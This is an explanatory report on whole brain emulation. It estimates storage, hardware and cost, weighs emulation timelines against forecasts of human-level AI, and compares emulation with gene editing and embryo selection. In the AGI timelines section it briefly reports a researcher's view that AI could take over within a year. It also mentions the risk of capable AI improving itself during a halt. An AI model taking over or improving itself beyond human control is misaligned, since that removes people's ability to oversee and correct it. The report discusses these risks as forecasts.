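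Storing a human scan would be expensive but manageable. Uncompressed, it would fill at least an eighth of the world's digital storage, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at roughly 16 zettabytes in 2025. Compressed a hundredfold, it would still take up at least 20 exabytes. At the LessWrong memo's prices, that would cost about $4.8 billion a year from a cloud provider, or $200 million to $1 billion if the project bought its own hardware. Moving the data should not be a problem either. A one-year scan in a single colour would produce 600 terabits a second, which compression could reduce to about 5, and Google's network inside a data centre can carry up to 13,000 terabits a second.

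Finding the update rules would cost extra, since a scan cannot show them. The memo estimates that each measurement on neurons grown in a dish would cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, including equipment, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than its estimate for the scan. Simulating the molecules at a synapse instead would cost $20,000 to $2 million per measurement with current methods. Nobody knows how many measurements are necessary, but if people share most of their update rules, the field would have to pay for the shared ones only once.

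### The hardware for one emulation

The 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues narrow this to two scenarios. The simpler one uses point neurons. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments that follow the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Neither scenario includes neuromodulation, glia or long-term learning, so neither emulation could form new memories.

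The memo takes the cost of the detailed scenario from data published with the 2025 report. A simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds updates everything 10,000 times a second. Each neuron takes 3.45 million operations a second and each synapse 80,000:

(8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶) + (1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Synapses account for 98% of the total. The standard unit of AI hardware is the Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the large matrix multiplications that AI models use. Simulating a brain instead requires many small, scattered updates, for which an H100 can do only about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second. The detailed scenario would therefore need 209,000 H100s for arithmetic alone.

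Memory bandwidth is a worse problem. Reading 16 bytes for each synapse 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes a second, and an H100 can read only about 3 terabytes a second from its own memory, so the emulation would need nine million chips. Keeping related data close together would help, but even a tenfold reduction would leave 900,000. The gap between arithmetic and memory speed has also widened. Every two years over the past two decades, arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

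Most of those updates are unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how it has changed since the last one. That takes about 100 operations per spike instead of 80,000 a second. For the whole brain, the computation falls by a smaller factor, between 10 and 50, because the neurons themselves still need constant updating and the chips have to send spikes to one another. Including long-term learning roughly doubles the work, and halving the precision of most numbers doubles the speed. The memo's resulting estimate is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. In its central case, about 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic.

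They could not hold the data, however. The simulation has to keep every synapse in fast memory, even when it is idle, which the memo estimates would take 3 to 5 petabytes. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that requires 37,500 to 62,500 H100s. The memo's central estimate is only 20,000, which would hold 1.6 petabytes. The calculation in its appendix reaches that figure by pruning, or deleting, many of the weakest synapses and rounding down. The appendix acknowledges that nobody has tested pruning on a biologically detailed brain model, and weak synapses might well store some of what a person has learned. Without pruning, about 40,000 chips is a better estimate.

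Schons also arrives at 20,000 GPUs, but for a human brain modeled with the simplest possible neurons. Each chip would have to sustain about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, several times what an H100 achieves on this kind of work. The two estimates give the same number of chips but differ on what those chips could run, so neither is strong evidence for the other.

Existing supercomputers are close to big enough to run an emulation. El Capitan, an American machine, has over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and has reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in a standard speed test, so on paper it could hold one detailed emulation and run it in real time. Supercomputers of this class typically cost about $600 million. Researchers still lack a scan of a human brain, the rules for updating the emulation, and software that could use such a machine efficiently.

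### How fast could it run?

According to the memo, an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. All the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. Each step simulates 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, so at N times human speed it can take at most 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the synapses and for communication. At ten times, it can take only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

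More chips would raise this limit. With 40,000 chips, each would update half as many neurons, and the emulation might run at ten times human speed. The hourly bill would double, but the cost per hour of thought would stay the same. Communication between chips sets a harder limit. At a hundred times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel from one chip to another and back.

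Programmers could avoid some of that waiting because signals in a brain are slow too. A spike moving at 10 metres a second takes ten simulation steps to travel a centimetre, so chips that model distant regions could exchange spikes in batches. But dividing the brain among more chips leaves each with a smaller piece and a larger share of connections to other chips, so past some point adding chips would mostly add messages between them.

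In practice, simulations run much slower than these speeds. A simulation of the human cerebellum on Japan's K computer was 578 times slower than real time. Fudan University's human-sized network needed 14,000 GPUs to reach 1/120 of real time, a delay Schons attributes mainly to communication. An emulation at five times human speed would have to run 600 times as fast as the Fudan network, with a more detailed model and not many more chips. Five times human speed is therefore a theoretical ceiling, and early emulations could be much slower than people.

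### Wages and AI prices

At $2 an hour per chip, a typical cloud price, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a range of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, which corresponds to 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Owning the hardware could be cheaper, since a $600 million supercomputer used for five years costs about $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff.

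A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. An emulation of one would cost 200 times as much if it ran in real time, and 40 times as much per hour of work if it ran at five times human speed. Without pruning, both ratios would double. Running one emulation for a year would cost $350 million, so running a hundred copies for about six weeks would cost as much as a $4 billion scan.

Emulation compares even less favourably with AI. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo in about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), which costs between 3 and 9 cents at the LessWrong memo's prices of $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulation working in real time would take several hours and cost over $100,000, roughly a million times as much. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a model may produce many more tokens while researching and reasoning, but even a thousand times as many would cost less than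 $100. The chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each.

At these prices, emulation is a poor way to buy ordinary intellectual work. The prices matter less to someone who wants a particular person's judgement or loyalty, which no AI system or new employee could supply.

### Simpler neurons and distillation

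Simpler neurons would save little money, because synapses fill the memory and the number of chips would hardly change. They would mainly make the emulation faster. A point neuron takes 4,000 to 40,000 operations a second, about a hundredth or less of the detailed neuron's 3.45 million. Updating the neurons would then take well under a microsecond per step, and the speed limit might rise to a few tens of times human speed. Saving memory would require simpler synapses too. If each synapse stored only its target and a single strength, it would take 6 bytes, and 170 trillion of them would fit on about 13,000 H100s.

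A more detailed emulation would cost more. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a realistic neuron might require hundreds of compartments instead of five. With 100 compartments per neuron, the neurons alone would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 20,000 chips would be too few to run the emulation in real time, which would take about 46,000.

Distillation could save far more money. Engineers would run the full emulation, record its behavior and train a smaller neural network to reproduce it. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations a second may be enough to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. Fifteen H100s could supply that for $30 an hour, less than many professionals earn.

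The table applies each assumption to the forecast the memo uses for the world's AI hardware, 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The last column shows how many emulations could run if all of that hardware were used for them.

| Version of the emulation | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour | Emulations worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed neurons, every synapse kept (3.5 petabytes) | 44,000 | $88,000 | About 900 |
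| Detailed neurons, some synapses pruned | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 |
| Detailed neurons, most synapses pruned | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 |
| Point neurons, 6-byte synapses | 13,000 | $26,000 | About 3,100 |
| Distilled to 10¹⁵ operations a second | 15 | $30 | About 2.7 million |

An emulation project would get only a small share of this. One per cent of the hardware could run about 20 emulations with some pruning, or nine without it. The same forecast reaches 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and 1% of those could run 50 pruned emulations. These numbers may be slightly off, because forecasters usually count H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed, whereas emulations mostly need memory. A newer Nvidia chip, the Blackwell Ultra, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 12,000 could hold a detailed emulation with all its synapses.

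The last row of the table depends on whether a distilled copy would still be the same mind. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, but describing a person's wiring takes about 2 petabytes by the memo's estimate. Distillation would have to discard more than 99.9% of that without losing the person's memories and skills. Much of the brain's detail may be redundant or serve purposes such as controlling the body, but Carlsmith's figure is for matching the brain's abilities, not copying a particular person. The result might therefore be a simulation of the person rather than an emulation.

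Training data would also be expensive. The memo's author thinks engineers could probably distil the next few seconds of someone's behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident about distilling how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. To record ten years of that development, a lab would have to run the full emulation for ten years of its own time. At five times human speed and $40,000 an hour, that would take two calendar years and cost about $700 million.

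## When could a human emulation arrive, and would human-level AI come first?

Forecasts for the first human emulation run from before 2040 to the end of the century, while some leading AI forecasters now expect AGI within a year or two. So AGI will probably come first, unless governments halt AI development for a long time. AGI could then bring emulation forward by decades.

### Forecasts for a human emulation

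Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if it's enough to model the electrical behaviour of neurons, and that emulation of simple mammals should be possible one or two decades earlier. This was mainly a forecast about computers. They estimated how many operations a second each level of detail would require, then extrapolated price trends to find when a project could afford that speed. Electrical models would need 10²² operations a second. On the trend for ordinary computers, $1 million would buy that speed in 2068 and $1 billion in 2049. On the faster trend for supercomputers, $1 million would be enough by 2033.

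The supercomputer trend was much too optimistic. It implied that a $1 million machine would reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019, but El Capitan, which is slightly faster, belongs to a class of machines that cost about $600 million. But newer estimates of the computing an emulation needs are roughly 700 to 30,000 times lower than 10²², so the two errors partly cancel.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added scanning and neuroscience to the forecast. In this model an emulation arrives when the last of three requirements does:

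T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The model generates 100,000 possible futures. For each one it randomly picks the level of detail required, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a path for computer prices that eventually levels off. Serious work on scanning starts within 30 years and takes about a decade, give or take another decade. Work on turning a scan into a working brain model starts at the same time, but how long it takes is much less predictable, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

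In the model, emulation arrives before 2064 in half of the futures where it succeeds. The middle half of the arrival dates run from 2053 to 2080, and only 2.4% fall before 2040. In 20% of all futures, computers never become good enough for emulation. The model also assumes that neuroscientists can learn to interpret a brain scan, so the 2064 median applies only if emulation is possible.

An earlier version used different data on computer prices. Its median was 2059, only five years sooner, but computers never became good enough in 51% of its futures. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Robin Hanson mainly objected to the assumption that computing costs will soon stop falling. In that version, they nearly stop by 2040.

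Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses, and his guess about hardware now looks too pessimistic. Hardware is the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the model's futures, yet an existing supercomputer could, on paper, hold a fairly detailed emulation. If that much detail is enough, scanning or neuroscience will come last, and the model tends to give earlier dates in those cases. Society would also get less warning. When hardware is the obstacle, researchers can emulate small animals for years before they can afford to emulate a human, whereas a breakthrough in neuroscience could come after a long period in which the field seemed stuck.

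Davidad's date is the earliest. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he describes his proposal as the first concrete plan he has seen that "might work to get human uploads before 2040", given unlimited funding. He was claiming only that it could be done. The dialogue's organiser summarised the requirements as 15 years and about $500 billion. Davidad's own cost estimate allows ten years for the scan, so a project would have to start scanning by the end of 2029, with about 600,000 microscopes already built, to finish before 2040.

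Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years, or roughly 2029 to 2034. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could push the human date into the 2090s.

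In May 2026 the Allen Institute also wrote that human emulation is likely a few decades away. Its article is about the report Schons led and quotes Schons and a co-author who works at the institute, so it is not an independent forecast.

| Forecast | Date | What would exist by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 roadmap | Before 2050 | Computers able to run an electrical model of a human brain |
| Sandberg, 2014 | 2064 (median) | One emulation running in real time |
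| Davidad, 2023 | Before 2040, with unlimited funding | A copy of a person, probably unable to form new memories |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A generic human brain |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | A few decades away | A human emulation, not further specified |

### Why the dates differ so much

Funding explains a lot of the spread. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working on emulation worldwide. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, roughly a ten-thousandth of what companies spend on AI. Basic neuroscience also helps, but estimates of its budget range from $500 million to $4 billion a year.

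Schons thinks the fly or fish emulation would take about $100 million, which is several years of funding for the whole field. The forecast of three to eight years therefore depends on researchers getting more money. The mouse date is also ambitious. BRAIN CONNECTS aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033, and an emulation would also need activity recordings and molecular data.

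The dates could shift by decades depending on how much biological detail an emulation needs. On the roadmap's trends, tracking the states of protein complexes instead of only electrical behaviour would delay affordable hardware by 19 to 32 years. Needing more detail could also delay scanning. Schons warns that an accurate neuron model might need hundreds of molecular labels, but repeated staining can currently show about 20, according to the LessWrong memo.

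The dates also depend on whose brain is emulated. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to cover everything. A generic brain could be very useful for studying disease, but it wouldn't have anyone's memories or education. Someone who wanted a hundred copies of a particular physicist would have to scan that physicist, which Schons considers a further, more speculative step.

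According to the memo, Schons's forecast covers even less, a brain with fixed synapses that behaves plausibly for only seconds or minutes. That reading may be unfair, since Schons lists changes in wiring among the things any viable emulation must include. Still, the late 2040s seems early for an emulation that could do a scientist's job.

### Would AGI come first?

AI timelines are much shorter, and they shortened further in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher bar than AGI, so AGI would come no later. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately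 slows AI development by much.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculate that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4%. When they adjusted the model to match this speedup, its median date for the superhuman researcher moved to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

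The exact year is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold, and the forecasters don't yet know why their model was wrong. But others have also shifted to earlier dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. It also notes that there are many sceptics.

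Even if AGI arrived in 2042 rather than 2027, it would still come before Schons's optimistic date for emulation. The LessWrong memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, with almost no overlap with emulation even on the slower schedule. Davidad's plan could compete only if it were funded, and the two versions of Sandberg's estimate put the chance of emulation before 2040 at 2.4% and 10%.

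Brain research might produce AGI before it produces an emulation, because an AI can borrow the brain's principles without copying its details. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* compares this to an inventor in 1900 with a mechanical bird that mostly worked. The inventor could have adapted it into an aeroplane, a much simpler machine.

Hanson is the best-known dissenter. As of 2024 he still expected emulations before other forms of cheap AGI, partly because he thought those might take more than a century. He could be right about emulation but wrong about the order. Emulations would come first on his schedule only if AI progress slowed drastically, and METR's estimate suggests that it is speeding up.

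### How much would AGI shorten the wait?

In the 2023 dialogue, davidad ranks the work by how soon AI could take it over. AI has been speeding up the tracing of neurons since about 2017. The next tasks are modelling a nervous system's activity from its connectome and directing microscopes to gather more information from fewer electrons or photons. Designing the microscopes and the machines that prepare tissue is harder. The hardest task is organising the manufacture and repair of all this equipment, which davidad thinks would require something close to superintelligence with its own fleet of robots.

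Sandberg adds that researchers may have to guess what their model of the brain is missing, a difficulty that has little to do with equipment. When an emulation doesn't match the animal, AI assistants could quickly check the simulator, the scan and the original experiment for errors. If all three are fine, the problem is in the model. Researchers could practise on fake data by turning a known artificial network into a realistic-looking brain, simulating a scan of it and trying to recover the original network. But such a test would include only mechanisms its designers already know about.

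Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process much, because emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by the speed of chemical reactions. If, say, a quarter of a 20-year programme were physical work that AI couldn't accelerate, the programme would still take five years even if AI did everything else instantly.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is more optimistic. It assumes that superintelligent AI makes all the software and planning essentially free, then adds up what is left.

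| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the update rules | 3–12 months | Two to four batches of lab-grown neurons, each needing 1–3 months to mature |
| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Scanning, emulating and checking behaviour, then fixing faults |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing the tissue |

The steps mostly have to happen in this order, since a mouse test means little without update rules, and a failed human scan would destroy the brain for nothing. They add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives a best case of six months, which is less than its own figures allow. It says more than a year is more realistic, while its summary says "several years".

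Even seven months leaves out a good deal, because some changes in synapses and wiring take days or weeks, and experiments on them have to run that long after the neurons mature. Simulating the molecules instead could avoid some of these experiments, but current simulations are extremely slow. The memo's appendix cites one in which ten seconds of activity in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which a synapse sits, took about ten days on one supercomputer node. At that speed, simulating an hour of activity would take about ten years. Better algorithms could make simulations much faster, though the memo still allows for at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

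Scanning the mouse's brain would take about seven microscope-years on the fast machines the memo assumes, so 80 of them could finish in about a month. Testing whether the emulation learns and remembers normally over several months would take longer. A mouse test also wouldn't confirm that the rules for human neurons are right. The memo suggests that a cautious project might test monkeys as well, which would take more time.

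The human scan is the least convincing part of the schedule. At the memo's rates, finishing in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes, and its appendix estimates that the world produces only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The memo adds no time for building them because it regards this as a modest industrial job that factories could do while researchers work on the update rules. However, nobody has yet built a microscope that is both fast and sharp enough, and the mouse test might show that the design has to change. The laboratory would also have to process 1.2 million blocks of tissue, or about 13,000 a day, each of which needs four or five days of preparation and imaging.

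A less hurried project might spend 6 to 12 months on the update rules, four months on the mouse, a year scanning the human brain with 16,000 microscopes, and three months on testing, for which the memo allows no time. That comes to two to two and a half years if nothing goes badly wrong. The work would also begin only once AI had removed all the non-physical obstacles, which might be some time after it reached human level.

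The memo's author is sceptical that a superintelligence would find a much faster way to scan, because any method must extract petabytes of information from features about 15 nanometres wide, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. Scanners that work on living brains are far too coarse or can't image deep enough. X-ray methods that avoid slicing have reached the necessary resolution only in samples tens of micrometres across, and at present speeds would take millions of years to scan a human brain. But the author admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives. Sandberg imagines a "disassembly chip" covered in sensors that would identify the molecules on a tissue surface, though he says it isn't feasible now.

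If AI did surpass the top experts in 2027 and someone made emulation a priority, the first human emulation could therefore arrive around 2030, long before the late 2040s. Emulation would no longer be a route to the first superintelligence, because this schedule assumes that superintelligent AI already exists. Even if emulation were possible that soon, it might not happen then, since AI could do most of the same work far more cheaply.

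### How emulation could still come first

A long halt to AI development would give emulation the best chance of arriving before human-level AI. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano has also called for a pause, but it is unclear whether a halt could last long enough.

If a halt to AI development collapses at a constant rate h per year, the probability that it lasts T years is e^(−hT), a simple model that the memo also uses. Emulation might take another 20 years if governments stopped AI at its present level. The halt would have a 37% chance of lasting that long at a collapse rate of 5% a year, and a 14% chance at 10% a year.

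Governments could instead wait until AI was good enough to do most of the neuroscience, then forbid anyone to make it more capable. If emulation took two and a half years from that point, the halt would have an 88% chance of lasting long enough at the lower rate and a 78% chance at the higher one. This plan is much more promising, but governments would have to stop AI development at just the right moment and prevent highly capable AI from improving itself while it worked on brains. The memo's author guesses there is about a 10% chance that geopolitics would permit a moratorium, even if emulations turned out to be useful.

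Without a halt to AI development, extra funding would probably work too slowly. According to the memo, spending on the scale of AI budgets would bring emulation forward, but would probably have almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away, because such a small field would first have to hire and train people and build laboratories. Some early work might also be wasted. For example, a mouse connectome finished now would be of little use for emulation if it lacked molecular labels that later turned out to matter.

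Asked what he would do first with $1 billion, davidad said he would start several organisations, each working on one problem, such as labelling membrane proteins, building an X-ray beamline for brains or finishing the worm emulation. Sandberg suggested starting with six microscopes and increasing the number tenfold each time the method worked. Getting from six to 600,000 would take five steps. If each step took a year and the scan then took ten, a project that began in 2027 would finish in 2042. Emulation would then come first only if AGI took much longer than most of these forecasters expect, or if a halt to AI development lasted most of those 15 years.

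## How far does emulation lag behind gene editing?

As a medical technology, gene editing is probably decades ahead of emulation. Doctors already treat patients with it, whereas nobody has emulated even a mouse. Neither technology has made anyone more intelligent so far, and gene editing's lead is much smaller for that purpose, because intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants and an edited child would take about two decades to grow up.

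### How editing works

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion pairs of chemical units called bases. CRISPR, which scientists turned into an editing tool in 2012, combines a cutting protein called Cas9 with a short piece of RNA that guides it to a matching stretch of DNA. Cas9 cuts both strands, and the cell repairs the break. The repair often adds or deletes a few bases, so the method works well for disabling genes but poorly for rewriting them.

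Base editing, which David Liu of Harvard and colleagues developed in 2016, cuts only one strand of DNA. A second protein, attached to the altered Cas9, converts one base into another, and the cell then changes the opposite strand to match. The University of Cambridge describes base editing as a more precise version of CRISPR that can change a single base pair in the whole genome.

Either tool can edit a patient's body cells or an embryo. Edits to body cells affect only the patient, who may still pass the original mutation on to children, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out. An edit to a newly fertilised egg should reach every cell of the future person, including eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. The edit would also take effect while the brain was forming. Editing an adult's brain would mean changing a large share of its billions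 of neurons after most of their development.

### Treatments for patients

In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, for sickle cell disease. Doctors remove blood-forming cells from the patient, edit them and put them back. Sales reached $99 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026).

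Base editing is close behind. In November 2026, Beam Therapeutics announced that its own sickle cell treatment had succeeded in a pivotal trial, the first positive late-stage result for base editing. The company plans to apply for approval as early as the end of the year (Gardner, 2026, *Beam's base editing therapy for sickle cell hits goal in pivotal trial*).

The FDA must also decide by 10 March 2027 on Intellia's lonvo-z, which would be the first approved CRISPR drug to edit cells inside the body. It disables a gene in the liver to prevent the dangerous swelling of hereditary angioedema. Nexithon Technologies' *The First CRISPR Drug That Edits You From the Inside* (2026) reports that the drug reduced attacks by 87% in the final trial, but notes that few people have taken it and that the edit is irreversible.

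In 2025 doctors treated a baby's potentially lethal genetic disorder with base-editing molecules designed for that one patient. An article in BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* collection presents the treatment as a possible blueprint for other diseases too rare for an ordinary trial. The FDA has since made such treatments easier to test. In October 2026 it proposed a way to approve "plug and play" therapies, which help different groups of patients with the same disease, according to *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026).

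CRISPR took 11 years to go from invention to an approved treatment. But Casgevy, lonvo-z and Beam's treatment act on blood-forming cells or the liver, which are much easier to reach than the brain.

### Embryos in 2026

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used CRISPR on human embryos, hoping to make children resistant to HIV. China imprisoned him for three years. He says the three children are healthy, but no one has independently examined them. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried to correct a gene for hereditary blindness in embryos. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost an entire chromosome, as Zimmer (2026) recounts in the New York Times.

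Egli's group has since had better results with base editing. Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, edited a gene that affects cholesterol and two that affect haemoglobin. When they delivered the editor as a protein, 61% of the 77 cells they sequenced had the cholesterol edit on both copies of the gene, 23% had it on one copy and 16% on neither. Eight of the 25 embryos they injected a day after fertilisation developed for several more days, but none of the 19 that received the editor as RNA did.

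Seven of nine embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells did not all have the same edits. A day after fertilisation, the egg has already copied its chromosomes, so the editor has to change four copies of the gene instead of two. Scientific American reports that preventing mosaicism might require injecting the editor earlier, 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation.

The June preprint reported no large deletions. The version *Nature* published in September reported some, though far fewer than with CRISPR. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) attributes the difference to early embryos being good at repairing damage to one DNA strand but much worse at repairing a break through both. Egli says in Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of "Precise" Gene Editing in Human Embryos* that the method is not yet safe for having children.

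Companies are nevertheless interested. Nucleus Genomics, which screens IVF embryos for disease risks and for genes linked to intelligence, will support Egli's next experiments, and its chief clinical officer co-authored the study. According to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026), another start-up, Origin Genomics in New York, wants to show that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The geneticist Fyodor Urnov told Zimmer that screening already lets prospective parents avoid genetic abnormalities, and that he expected embryo editing to appeal to people who want to enhance their children.

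Heritable gene editing also faces legal obstacles. A survey described in the Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) found that 75 countries prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that no country explicitly permitted it. In the United States, a clause in the FDA's budget has stopped the agency from considering trials with heritably modified embryos. Wagner describes in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA* how a congressional committee restored the clause in 2019. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for enforceable international rules in October 2026.

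At the end of 2026, the three technologies compare as follows:

| Stage | Editing body cells | Editing embryos | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in animals | Yes | Yes | Not in any mammal; only partial models of simpler animals |
| Works in a person | Yes, for a few diseases | Three births claimed, health unverified | No |
| Approved for use | Yes, since 2023 | No, and illegal in many countries | No |
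| Shown to raise a person's cognitive ability | No | No | No |

### What choosing an embryo could add

Sickle cell disease comes from a mutation in a single gene, but thousands of variants affect intelligence, each very slightly. Researchers look for these variants by comparing many people's genomes with their test scores or education. They then add up the estimated effects to get a polygenic score, which predicts where someone is likely to fall in the range of test scores or education.

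Clinics can already use these scores to choose among IVF embryos without editing anything. A simple model of the expected gain in IQ points is

gain = i(n) × 15 × √(r²/2)

Here i(n) is how far the best of n embryos should lie above the average, in standard deviations. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The model halves r² because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that in the whole population.

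Choosing the best of five embryos using a score that explains 12% of the variation would add about 4 points, and choosing the best of ten would add 6. A typical IVF cycle produces about five embryos, according to Sarah Constantin's *Superbabies putting the pieces together*. In *Embryo editing*, Gwern used an older score, published in 2013, and calculated a maximum gain of only 2.58 points from choosing the best of ten. That fits the model if the older score explained 2.5% of the variation.

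GeneSmith, a pseudonymous writer who runs a start-up that develops tools for editing many genes at once, is a little more optimistic. GeneSmith puts the current gain from selection at 2 to 8 points, depending mainly on the mother's age, the number of egg retrievals, the parents' ancestry and the clinic. With the 12% score, a gain of 8 points would take about 40 embryos.

All these gains assume that the chosen embryo leads to a birth and that the score predicts as well between siblings as between strangers. The score may be less accurate between siblings, because some of its accuracy can come from family background, which siblings share. Geneticists have also criticised Nucleus's IQ predictions for their low accuracy.

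Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025) estimates that the best of 500 would have an IQ about 12 points above the parents', less than three times the gain from choosing among five. Better genetic scores would help, and GeneSmith thinks the main thing missing is IQ results from people whose genomes are already on file. But gains grow only with the square root of the share of variation a score explains, so doubling that share would raise them by about 40%.

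### Why editing may add less at first

The gain from editing grows in proportion to the number of edits, as long as the effects add up. Some advocates think editing already known variants could raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. If each successful edit added 0.1 points, a 30-point gain would take 300 edits.

Egli guesses that one embryo could take "three or four, maybe even five" edits. Five edits would add half a point at 0.1 points each, or 2.5 points at half a point each. Even the larger figure is less than the expected gain from choosing the best of five embryos, so selection looks like the stronger and safer method for the next few years.

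Editing also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence, while embryo selection does not. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant may predict IQ only because it lies close to another one that affects the brain. An embryo with the predictive variant usually has its neighbour too, so a clinic can choose the right embryo without knowing which of the two matters. Editing the wrong one would achieve nothing. If only a third of the 300 edits hit variants that affect intelligence, the gain would fall from 30 points to 10.

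The risk of serious damage grows with every edit. Suppose each edit had a 1% chance of causing such damage, independently of the others. An embryo with 300 edits would have only a 5% chance of escaping it. At 0.1% per edit, the chance would be 74%, which still seems far too low for making a child. Missed edits would matter less, since each would reduce the gain by only a fraction of a point, but they could leave different cells with different combinations of edits.

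Constantin doubts that editing hundreds of genes at once would be wise even if the tools allowed it. Many variants affect several traits, so a change that improved reasoning could do harm elsewhere. Algernon's law is an evolutionary version of this worry. If higher intelligence helped our ancestors reproduce, evolution should already have spread any available mutation that raised it, unless the mutation had some other drawback. That drawback may no longer matter, though. For example, a brain that used more energy would have been a serious burden in a famine but is a minor one for someone with plenty to eat.

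### Benson-Tilsen's comparison

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of genetic enhancement, compares these methods with several others in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average intelligence, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. His summary table gives a number for each method, but he stresses that he made the numbers up, so the reasoning in the text is more useful.

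| Method | Benson-Tilsen's view of its potential | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | No limit from the size of the skull | Little knowledge of the slow processes in neurons; very expensive experiments |
| Editing an adult's brain | 2 to 3 standard deviations at best | Delivery, DNA damage, and genes that have finished their work |
| Choosing or editing an embryo's genome | More than 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points | Preparing the cell for healthy development; the child has to grow up |
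| Linking brain areas or people with electrodes | Possibly large with over a million connections | Implants have fewer than 10,000 and kill more neurons than they record |
| Transplanting lab-grown neurons | Uncertain | Risky surgery; new cells may not connect usefully |

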